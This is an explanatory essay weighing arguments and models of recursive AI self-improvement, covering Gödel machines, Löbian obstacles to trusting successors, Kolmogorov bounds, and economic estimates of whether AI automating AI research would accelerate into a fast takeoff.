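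Chollet argued that progress is linear, claiming that no complex system in the real world grows by a constant percentage. Yudkowsky pointed out that the world economy has done so for a long time. He broadly agreed that recent science has not accelerated, but blamed human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to hamper a single unified agent. Neither point shows that there would be an intelligence explosion. According to a post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, a savings account paying 1 percent interest also grows exponentially. At that rate, the balance would take about 70 years to double.

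### What a program cannot give itself

Several sceptics argue that a self-improving program would lack something it could get only from outside. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes this precise for the task of prediction, which he considers part of every other kind of intelligence. He models the AI as an ideal statistical reasoner that follows Bayes's rule:

*P*(*H*|*D*) = *P*(*D*|*H*) × *P*(*H*) ÷ *P*(*D*)

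Here *P*(*H*) is the prior, the probability the reasoner gives a hypothesis before seeing the data *D*. *P*(*D*|*H*) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and *P*(*H*|*D*) is the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the data. Benthall considers four ways such a reasoner might make better predictions. It can calculate the formula more accurately, until the calculation is perfect. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot improve its prior by thinking, because the prior is by definition what it believed before it learned anything. Finally, it can use better data, which have no upper limit, but it has to collect them. Benthall concludes that a system trying to improve its predictions would mainly need faster hardware and better data, and it can get neither by editing its code. He does not consider the argument decisive.

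The weakness of Benthall's argument is that we can learn little from a limit unless we know how far away it is. Exact Bayesian calculation is infeasible for almost any realistic problem, and present systems may be very far from the best possible approximation. If so, better algorithms could improve a program a great deal before it came near Benthall's limits. Yudkowsky makes the same objection to arguments of this form in the MIRI reply, noting that a supernova is extremely hot even though its temperature is finite.

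Benthall's treatment of the prior also fits real systems badly. In a neural network, the architecture and training method largely serve as the prior, because they determine which patterns the network learns easily. Engineers change both all the time and find out by testing which changes help. So a real AI could improve its prior, but it would need experimental results. Benthall's argument therefore holds only in a weaker form, in which the AI still needs data and hardware but can get the data from its own training experiments.

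The research organisation Forethought gives a more recent answer in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). It accepts that AIs above the human level would have no better human data to learn from and would have to produce their own. It expects this to slow every step by about the same proportion, so if each step would otherwise have taken less time than the one before, it still will. For example, if successive generations would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and a shortage of data makes each take 50% longer, they will take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress will still accelerate.

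The result depends on the delay being proportional. If every generation instead needed a fixed three months to gather data from the outside world, the steps would take 15, 9, 6 and 4.5 months, and none would take less than three. Forethought's answer is therefore more convincing in fields like mathematics and programming, where an AI can generate and check its own data, than in fields where it has to wait for outside events.

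### Harder ideas and slower parts

Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones, and his argument, unlike Benthall's, doesn't depend on a model of the reasoner. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily fooled fish get caught first. Drug companies won approval for more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. He adds that the difficulty lies in the problem and not in the researcher, so replacing people with AIs would not remove it. The one exception he allows is that humans have to spend longer and longer learning what is already known, and an AI would suffer less from that. Yudkowsky had made this point to Chollet, writing that every new human starts from scratch because nobody can copy knowledge from one brain to another.

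Progress doesn't always slow when ideas get harder to find. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, according to a study Thorstad cites, but chips kept improving at a steady exponential rate because the industry kept adding people and money. An AI that could run many copies of itself would also be adding researchers. Thorstad's argument succeeds if the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the AI can increase its research effort, but the fishing analogy gives no measure of either rate.

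How far the AI has to go also matters. Thorstad writes that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. His argument concerns an increase in intelligence of many orders of magnitude, because Chalmers imagined a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A system might be much less extreme than that and still count as superintelligent, if it greatly exceeded the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

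Thorstad argues less convincingly that intelligence grows slowly even when computing power grows fast. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear improvement. But the research on chess and Go measured improvement by Elo rating, which is a logarithmic scale. A 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead means about a hundred to one. A program that gains 400 points every ten years therefore improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. There is no agreed unit of intelligence that would show which of these is the right measure.

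His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the remaining tenth cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Applied to research, if *w* is the share of the time that researchers spend waiting for tests, and their thinking becomes *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is:

1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *s*)

If thinking becomes a thousand times faster, research goes about ten times faster when waiting takes up a tenth of the time, and only about twice as fast when it takes up half. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers running a thousand times faster, with no new physical experiments except on computers, might make progress fifty times faster. Under the formula, a fifty-fold gain requires waiting to take up only about 2 percent of the time. Yudkowsky does not use the formula, and he assumes that the faster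 researchers would reduce the waiting by switching to smaller and quicker experiments. That would allow a larger speed-up, provided the results of small experiments reliably apply to large systems.

General friction can also be a bottleneck. *Lossy self-improvement*, from the newsletter Interconnects, argues that models will become central to AI development but that the self-improvement loop will lose efficiency as it runs, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential. If friction takes a constant share of each gain, growth is slower but still exponential. For example, a loop that gains 10 percent per round and loses a third of that gain still grows by almost 7 percent per round. Growth becomes linear only if the losses increase as the models improve. That could well happen if more capable models are harder to train and evaluate, but it needs its own evidence.

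### A hundred small improvements

If the sceptics are right that there is no decisive insight and that every advance needs a test, small gains could still add up to superintelligence. In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin (2018) argues that modest optimisations of an AI's hardware, learning, code and goals could combine into a mild form of superintelligence, even with diminishing returns at each level.

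If superintelligence required a thousandfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, the gain could come from a single discovery or from about 100 improvements of 7.15 percent each, since 1.0715 to the 100th power is about 1,000. The table shows how long the gain would take if the tests had to run one after another.

| Where the thousandfold gain comes from | Tests needed | At one week per test | At one hour per test |
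|---|---|---|---|
| One discovery | 1 | 1 week | 1 hour |
| 100 improvements of 7.15% | 100 | about 2 years | about 4 days |
| The same, but only one idea in ten works | about 1,000 | about 19 years | about 6 weeks |
| Each improvement 1% smaller than the last | about 410 | about 8 years | about 17 days |
| Each improvement 5% smaller than the last | never reached | never | never |

The second row shows what the sceptics expect, which is many advances that each need a test. This takes either two years or four days, depending on how long each test takes, so the number of advances doesn't determine the speed. If each test took an hour, even an AI that failed nine times for every success would finish in six weeks, which would count as a fast takeoff.

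Diminishing returns can prevent the AI from ever reaching its goal, which the number of advances alone cannot do. In the last row, each improvement is 5 percent smaller than the one before, so even an endless series would raise efficiency only about fourfold, however fast the tests were. In the row above, where each improvement is just 1 percent smaller than the last, the AI reaches its goal but needs about four times as many advances. The difference between 1 percent and 5 percent would be very hard to see early on, because after ten improvements the two systems would be about 1.9 and 1.7 times as efficient as at the start.

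The cost of each test matters as much as its length. An hour might be enough to train a very small model, but some changes that improve small models don't help larger ones. If each idea had to be tested in a full-sized training run lasting two months, 100 improvements made one after another would take almost 17 years. Testing ideas in parallel would be faster but require many more chips, and researchers would still have to check that the successful ideas worked together.

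Faster thinking does not remove the time each test takes from any of these calculations, just as it could not remove the fixed month of testing from Chalmers's series of machines. Philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows more generally that growth can head towards infinity in a finite time only if the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without this.

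Determining which row of the table is closest to the truth requires empirical evidence. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the disagreement among experts mainly to a lack of strong evidence. The obstacles it mentions are that new algorithms are getting harder to find and that better software may depend heavily on computing power.

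## Mathematical results on programs that rewrite themselves

Logicians and computer scientists have designed theoretical programs that change themselves only after proving that the change would help. Their results show most clearly how far reasoning alone could take a self-improving AI.

### The Gödel machine

The best-known design is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in *Gödel Machines* (2003). Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself. The machine runs two programs, and it can overwrite both. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs. The process goes like this:

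1. The machine starts with a list of axioms about its hardware, its own initial code, the costs and rewards of its actions, and whatever its builders know about the environment.
2. It also has a formula for its goal, called the utility. A typical choice is the total reward it can expect between now and the end of its life.
3. The proof searcher runs many short programs that write out proofs, applying the rules of logic to the axioms. These programs also write candidate rewrites of the machine's code.
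4. The searcher looks for a proof that switching to a candidate at a particular time would bring higher utility than leaving the code as it is.
5. If it finds such a proof before that time has passed, the machine makes the switch. The new code may replace anything in the old software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite made in this way is "globally optimal". If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching, so the utility of leaving the code alone already includes the value of any better rewrite it might find later. If waiting were worth more than switching, the machine could not prove that it should switch now. It therefore never accepts a small gain that would rule out a larger one.

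The theorem assumes that someone can write the goal as a formula and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. But consistent axioms can still describe the hardware or the environment wrongly, and the machine could then prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. The theorem also only compares switching now with waiting, so it does not show that the machine will ever find a rewrite it can prove useful, or that the improvement will be large. Schmidhuber acknowledges that for some environments and goals the machine could never prove that any rewrite was worth making.

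### Why no practical version exists

Searching for proofs takes an enormous amount of computation. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs and gives longer ones a smaller share. If the programming language has 16 instructions, a program ten instructions long gets about a trillionth of the time, so the search may take about a trillion times as many steps as that program would need alone. For a program of 40 instructions, the factor is about 10⁴⁸. The search is optimal up to a constant factor, as Schmidhuber says, but a constant this large makes it useless in practice. The machine could in principle prove that a faster searcher would be better and install it, but it would have to find that proof with the initial one.

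Some improvements are easy to prove. Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. The machine only has to show that the edit will save more time over the machine's lifetime than it takes to make, without calculating the expected reward.

A new learning rule for a neural network is much harder to justify by proof. The machine would have to derive from its axioms how well the network will perform after training on data it may not have seen yet, and no existing theory of neural networks is strong enough for that. Schmidhuber proposes handling uncertainty by adding the axioms of probability theory. The machine could then prove that a rewrite helps on average, but it would still need correct assumptions about the environment to calculate that average.

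Schmidhuber is not worried by rewrites that the machine cannot prove useful, since in such cases "humans cannot do much either". However, AI researchers regularly improve neural networks with changes they have tested but not proved useful.

The Gödel machine, the standard theoretical model of improvement by reasoning, also makes some use of experiments. It can run a program and treat the observed output as a theorem, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does. It can also rewrite itself to carry out experiments on its environment, if it can prove that the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks.

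### Trusting a successor

An agent that acts only on proofs also has trouble approving a successor that does the same. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A property "tiles" if each version of an agent passes it on to the next.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses a simplified agent to show what goes wrong. The agent has a safe default action. An untrusted component suggests other actions, and the agent takes one only if it comes with a valid proof that it is at least as good as the default. Suppose the component suggests replacing the agent with a successor that works the same way and uses the same formal system, *T*, for its proofs.

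A person would probably approve the successor, because it will depart from its default only when *T* proves that the alternative is at least as good, and the person believes that whatever *T* proves is true. The agent can confirm how the successor works by reading its code, but it reasons in *T*, and *T* cannot prove that everything *T* proves is true.

The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic:

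If *T* proves "if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ* is true", then *T* proves *φ*.

By Löb's theorem, a formal system *T* can prove "if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ*" only if it can already prove *φ*. When *φ* is the false statement 0 = 1, the quoted statement is equivalent to *T* never proving a contradiction. If *T* proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

The agent needs to trust the successor's proofs about actions that nobody has considered yet. If its builders add an axiom that all such proofs are correct, the agent can prove that every possible action, including disastrous ones, is at least as good as the successor's default. Without that axiom, an agent using ZFC, the standard foundation for mathematics, can't approve even obviously safe rewrites.

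The agent could avoid the problem by predicting everything the successor will do, but then the successor could hardly be much more intelligent than the agent. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with the requirement that an agent be able to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, discuss the same requirement for successors far more intelligent than the agent.

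Too much trust causes a different failure, which Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed but does not care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. The button gets pressed either way, so the agent waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so none presses it. An agent restricted to ZFC cannot complete this argument, so it presses the button now.

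The Gödel machine has the same difficulty with trust. Fallenstein and Soares point out that their agent becomes essentially a Gödel machine if, by default, it keeps acting on proofs in the future. It must then compare each rewrite with what its current code would later prove and do, which makes it very hard to prove that any rewrite is better.

One of several partial ways around the obstacle is to give the agent a stronger formal system than its successor. Let *T*₀ be ZFC, and let each later system add the axiom that whatever the system below it proves is true. An agent using *T*₇ can then trust a successor using *T*₆, but after seven rewrites its descendant has only ZFC and can't justify another rewrite. Starting with *T*₁₀₀₀ allows a thousand rewrites, but each one still weakens the system.

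A more promising method lets each system trust a stronger one, but only about statements that a computer can check for any particular length of time, such as "the AI does not destroy the world in the first *t* steps". Fallenstein and Soares explain that an agent can then justify an unlimited series of rewrites. The LessWrong post *Working through a small tiling result* traces a similar failure to the requirement that one proof of fixed length show that future proofs of any length are reliable. It proposes handling successors as they arise instead.

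Agents can also rely on probabilities instead of proofs, because Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent that chooses its entire future behaviour at once to maximise expected utility never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof assumes that the environment rewards the agent only for its outward behaviour, not for how it thinks. They find the result unsatisfying because such an agent never has to trust a later version of itself. For an agent that makes its choices one at a time, they must also assume that those choices already fit together well, which is close to assuming that the agent can trust itself. They describe all their results as sketches. An earlier probabilistic system was still subject to the procrastination paradox.

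Löb's theorem is a much greater obstacle to guaranteeing an AI's safety than to increasing its ability. People can't prove that their own reasoning is sound, but they still make discoveries and train successors who surpass them. An AI that accepted good evidence instead of proof could do the same. Its developers would then have no proof that later versions kept the properties they cared about, which is why most of the research on tiling comes from people concerned with safety.

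### Whether a closed program can gain information

Another objection is that a program that receives nothing from outside cannot gain much information, so it cannot become much more intelligent. Matt Mahoney, who writes data-compression software, made a version of this argument using Kolmogorov complexity. An object's Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a short program can print it. A million random coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, since the program has to contain the flips.

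Suppose a program *P*₁ rewrites itself repeatedly with no outside input and no random numbers. Anyone who has *P*₁ can produce its *n*th version by running it until it has made *n* − 1 rewrites. The shortest program for the *n*th version therefore can't be much longer than the shortest program for *P*₁ plus a description of the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits:

*K*(*P*ₙ) ≤ *K*(*P*₁) + about log₂ *n* + a constant

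Even a trillion rewrites would add only about 40 bits, plus the constant and minor overhead. The calculation is correct, but Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of ability because it does not depend on how long a program takes to run.

For example, a short chess program can play perfectly by following every possible line of play to the end and choosing the move with the best guaranteed result. The rules and the search procedure fit on a few pages, so perfect play has a low Kolmogorov complexity. But chess has more than 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and a computer that examined a billion a second would need over 10²⁷ years to examine them all. A program that found a way to play nearly as well in a few seconds would be vastly better at chess in practice, although its Kolmogorov complexity might hardly have changed. AlphaGo Zero improved at Go in much the same way.

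The objection is stronger for facts that a program cannot calculate from the information it already has, such as the strength of a new material or a person's medical history. It needs outside data to learn those facts, as Benthall argued.

AI research is partly like chess in this respect. The training code, data and random seed determine a network's weights, at least if the hardware always does the arithmetic in the same order. So the result of a training run may contain almost no new information in Kolmogorov's sense, even though researchers can't predict it without doing the run. The Kolmogorov bound therefore doesn't stop an AI with enough chips from learning how to build better networks without fresh data. But it would learn by running experiments on its own computers, as the sceptics say it would have to.

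### Upper limits

Marcus Hutter, another computer scientist, asked whether intelligence has a maximum in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a response to Chalmers. One way to make the question precise is a measure that he had developed with Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind. It scores an agent *π* by the reward it can expect in every computable environment *μ*, with more weight on simpler environments:

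intelligence of *π* = the sum over all *μ* of 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *V* is the agent's expected total reward in the environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1, however fast it thinks. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter invented, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. But as Schmidhuber notes, it generally needs unlimited computing power for every input, so nobody can build it.

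Intelligence cannot grow to infinity on this measure, but that rules out only an intelligence explosion that is literally unlimited. As with Benthall's limits, the maximum may be far above the best humans, so a system could be superintelligent without coming near it. A bounded score can also make large differences look small. For example, an agent that goes from 99 to 99.9 percent of the maximum gains only 0.9 percentage points but closes nine-tenths of the remaining gap.

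Hutter also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion. If a society of minds and everything around them ran a thousand times faster, outsiders would see very rapid progress, but the inhabitants would notice no change. Chalmers's machines speed up with every generation, so part of the explosion in his example is a gain in speed rather than in the quality of thought.

### Thresholds for self-improvement

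Two papers from 2026 look for a point beyond which self-improvement can sustain itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) starts from John von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models face a similar threshold. To cross it, a model would need introspection, which they define as the ability to simulate its own operations and work out what to change.

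Zhang and colleagues base their mathematics on Kleene's second recursion theorem, which implies that a program in any general programming language can obtain its own source code and do any computation with it. A simple example is a quine, a program that prints its own code. Zhang and colleagues use the same technique to construct a program that simulates itself inside a virtual machine and can modify any part of itself. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modification is an improvement. They show that their program is equivalent to a Gödel machine under a particular definition of equivalence, so Schmidhuber's optimality theorem also applies to it.

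These results show that a program can examine itself, but they don't show that language models must do so to improve. Zhang and colleagues present the threshold as a hypothesis based on an analogy, and say that Kleene's theorem alone does not show that current models fall below it. The theorem also makes access to one's own code seem less important as a threshold, because any general programming language allows it. Knowing which changes would help is much harder. A program that fully simulates a modified version of itself has to do all of that version's computation, which amounts to testing it. Introspection could save effort if the program found a shortcut, but Kleene's theorem doesn't provide one.

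In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), the threshold depends on the whole research process, including any people who take part in it. Mikhail Burtsev compares how much AI progress helps further research with how quickly the research gets harder:

*R* = *χ* × *a* ÷ *σ*

Here *a* is how strongly a small gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, *χ* is the fraction of that benefit that gets through testing and other bottlenecks into the next system, and *σ* is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Burtsev proves that a small extra gain in ability leads to larger gains in later development cycles if *R* is above 1, and that its effect dies away if *R* is below 1. The proof covers only small changes around an existing course of progress, over a period in which *a*, *χ* and *σ* stay roughly constant.

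In the simplest version of the model, adding researchers or chips speeds up progress without changing *R*. The speed of progress alone therefore can't prove whether AI is amplifying its own development. However fast research is, the extra gain can grow by at most a factor of *R* per development cycle. If *R* is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the gain needs at least ten months to double. With a one-week cycle, it could double in 12 days.

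Self-amplification can also end while progress continues. In Burtsev's main example, ability runs from 0 today to a limit of 1 for the current approach to AI, and *σ* equals 2 ÷ (1 − ability). If the realised benefit, *χ* × *a*, stays at 5, then *R* starts at 2.5 and falls to 1 when ability reaches 0.6. Burtsev places superintelligence at 0.8, only for illustration, so the system would have to get from 0.6 to 0.8 without self-amplification. A major discovery could raise the limit and restart self-amplification.

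Organisations can cross the threshold together even if none could alone. If two companies each have an *R* of 0.8 from their own work, and each benefits from the other's advances at a strength of 0.3, their combined *R* is 1.1.

Burtsev's results follow from his assumptions, but they do not show whether *R* is above 1 today, because nobody has measured all three of its components. He presents his simulations as illustrations, not forecasts.

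### Trial in place of proof

No program can recognise every useful rewrite of itself, and nobody knows how to write axioms from which a realistic learning system could prove that a better design would work. At present, proof alone can guarantee improvement in such systems only for limited changes, such as a faster subroutine. These results don't prevent a program from trying a change, measuring the effect and keeping what works.

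Schmidhuber had used this approach before he designed the Gödel machine. His success-story algorithm let a learning program modify itself, then undid any modification that had not led to faster reward. He considers the Gödel machine far more powerful in theory, but the earlier programs actually ran, and one solved a complex task in an environment it could only partly observe. The more recent Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on testing instead of proof.

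Testing is less reliable than proof. If each accepted change has a 1 percent chance of doing hidden damage, a hundred changes have about a 37 percent chance of doing none. The program can undo damage that a later test reveals, but a flaw that no test detects will remain and may affect every change that follows.

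## Economic models of AI improving AI

Economic models of AI progress treat research as a flow of small advances rather than individual discoveries. They describe how much the flow grows with more research effort and how much it shrinks as the easy ideas run out. People who doubt that there will be a single decisive insight can accept these models, since the models don't include one. But the models also show how a series of small advances could accelerate once AI does the research.

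### The growth equation

Most of the models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones used in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Applied to AI, it relates algorithmic efficiency, *A*, to the amount of research labour, *L*:

*dA/dt* = *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. That is a factor of about two and a half each year.

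The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If it is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent *β* measures how much harder ideas get to find. If *β* is 0, a team of constant size raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If *β* is above 0, that percentage falls as efficiency rises, so the team has to keep growing to maintain the pace. Economists have found *β* well above 0 in industries from farming to semiconductors.

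AI could make the team grow without anyone hiring people or buying chips. If a company's chips can run a thousand AI researchers today, they can run two thousand after efficiency doubles, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *L* with *A* gives:

*dA/dt* = *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate, *A*^(*λ*−*β*), which rises with *A* if *λ* is larger than *β* and falls if *λ* is smaller. Economists usually express this comparison as the returns to research, *r* = *λ* ÷ *β*. When *λ* is 1, *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles whenever cumulative research input doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of research effort raises efficiency by more than enough to produce the next doubling, and progress accelerates.

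The table shows what happens if *λ* is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

| *r* | Length of the next three doublings | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months | about 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7, 9.5 and 8.5 months | about 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12, 12 and 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.83 | 13.8, 15.9 and 18.4 months | about 21 years |
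| 0.5 | 24, 48 and 96 months | about 1,000 years |

With *r* = 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 41 months, when efficiency becomes infinite in the equation. Ideas still get harder to find in that row, because *β* is 0.5, but the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty. The Noahpinion blog post *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas used their own economic model and found that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Their finding makes acceleration less likely, but whether it happens depends on whether *β* is larger than *λ*.

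The value of *r* also doesn't measure how fast progress is when AI takes over the research. If the first doubling took one month instead of twelve, every time in the table would be a twelfth as long. Efficiency would then rise a thousandfold in under two years even with *r* = 0.83, where progress continually slows.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* from periods when people did the research. If efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. When both triple every year, *r* is 1. If efficiency grew tenfold a year while research input tripled, *r* would be about 2.1, because a tenfold increase contains about 2.1 times as many doublings as a threefold one.

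*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) discusses the hypothesis that a system able to run the whole AI development cycle by itself, from choosing research questions to testing the finished model, would set off a runaway loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects ranges for *r* from that paper and three others: *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill).

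| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | none given | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, and the estimate for language models, the most relevant field, is the highest. But three of the five ranges include values both above and below 1. Across Davidson and Houlden's range, a thousandfold gain could take anywhere from two and a half years to almost 18,000 years, even if the first doubling takes 12 months in every case.

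More data of the same kind would help less than expected because research staff and computing power grew together. Progress might have been much slower if more people had worked on AI without extra chips. In that case, *r* would overstate what extra AI researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of chips. How far labour can substitute for computing power is a separate empirical question.

### How long each round takes

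The growth equation assumes that each gain in AI speeds up research immediately. Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that AI instead improves in steps, one for each round of the feedback loop.

Under this assumption, efficiency in the example with *r* = 2 stays finite at every date. Suppose each round takes three months, and the AI researchers work throughout it at the efficiency they had when it began. After 42 months, efficiency has risen only about fortyfold, whereas in the continuous version it has already become infinite. Growth is still fast and speeds up with every round, and the total gain passes a thousandfold in month 54.

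Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if generations shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into that time. Chalmers's machines would meet this condition, because each generation takes half as long as the one before. Generations of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, continuing as 12 divided by the generation's number, would not. They also shrink towards zero, but their total length eventually passes any limit. If generations do shorten fast enough, the AI's ability reaches infinity even if each one adds only the same small amount. Otherwise, it can't reach infinity in a finite time, however much each generation adds.

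Ord says a round of improvement could take decades for a new method of making chips, months for a better way of training a model, and seconds for a better scaffold. He expects the fastest loops to level off quickly because each improves only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

Ord considers it very unlikely that the rounds could become arbitrarily short. He finds it plausible that progress would go through several stages. It would start at a steady percentage rate set by human research. The rate would climb as AI takes over and the rounds get shorter, then settle at a much higher steady level once the rounds can't get any shorter. Finally, progress would level off as the AI approaches some upper limit.

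His result is less reassuring than it may sound. He isn't sure anyone in the field expects literally infinite growth, and he warns that a constant speed-up could be dangerous on its own. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed the same, the world would get a decade of progress every year. That could lead to a fast takeoff even without self-sustaining acceleration, if a decade of human research were enough to reach superintelligence.

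### Tasks AI cannot yet do

Because the growth equation counts research labour in a single unit, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since it means that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks that complement each other, so that a surplus of one kind of work cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. Tadepalli also distinguishes progress in capability, the share of tasks AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

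Suppose AI can do 90 percent of research tasks and its efficiency on them rises without limit. The human researchers all move to the remaining 10 percent. If no task can substitute for any other, total research output can rise at most tenfold, as in the earlier bottleneck calculation. With the degree of substitution Tadepalli uses, the limit is about 370 times the output of the humans alone. That would be a dramatic increase, but output would then stay at that level until AI learned some of the remaining tasks.

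Learning more tasks is not enough to sustain an acceleration either. If a company's chips can do as much work as its human staff, research output can at most double, even if AI becomes able to do every task, because each newly automated task takes chips away from another. A self-sustaining acceleration requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough, and Tadepalli expresses each as a number that, like *r*, must exceed 1.

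Efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, and dividing the first growth rate by the second gives 1.07. The corresponding figure for capability is 3.45, which Tadepalli calculates from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of its growth to better software. From the lengths of METR's tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before.

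Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with different plausible inputs to allow for uncertainty. Both numbers exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the runs. In 37 percent, capability grew fast enough but efficiency did not, and in 7 percent, efficiency grew fast enough but capability did not. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability, because the inputs come from noisy data about the past. Efficiency is the largest source of uncertainty. Estimates of its growth range from about 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year, depending on what researchers measure.

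The capability figure is probably less reliable than it looks. It assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, but some short tasks may remain out of reach, such as deciding whether an odd result deserves another month of work. The model also leaves out experimental compute, as Tadepalli acknowledges, so in all 200,000 runs research never has to wait for chips to test an idea. The sceptics consider that delay the most important one, so the model's results are not evidence against their view.

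However, if an AI became far better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would treat this only as doing that task more efficiently. Someone who expects superhuman judgement to drive the acceleration would therefore think the model too pessimistic.

### Several loops at once

Cunningham and colleagues offer a more general condition that doesn't require an equation for the whole of AI research. It uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 percent. In their basic model, efficiency affects the pace of new discoveries in two ways. It affects the pace directly, because past discoveries can make the next ones harder or easier. It also makes AI more capable, and more capable AI makes discoveries faster. Adding the effects gives a total elasticity:

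total elasticity = *a* + (*b* × *c*)

Here *a* is the direct effect of efficiency on the pace of discovery, *b* is the effect of AI capabilities on that pace, and *c* is the effect of efficiency on capabilities. If *a* + *b* × *c* is above 1, a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises the pace of discovery by more than 1 percent, and progress accelerates. The condition that *r* exceed 1 is a special case of this for the simple growth equation, where *a* is 1 − *β* and *b* × *c* is *λ*, so the total exceeds 1 exactly when *λ* exceeds *β*.

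The elasticities can change, though the simple equation treats them as fixed. If *a* is 0.2, *b* is 0.6 and *c* is 1, the total is 0.8, and any acceleration fades. If AI becomes more useful in research and *b* rises to 0.9, the total is 1.1, and progress starts to sustain its own acceleration. The self-sustaining acceleration would end if *b* fell below 0.8, perhaps because the company had too few chips to test everything its AI researchers proposed. Cunningham and colleagues list several shortages that could have this effect: human judgement, data, and computing power for experiments, for running the AI researchers or for training the final model.

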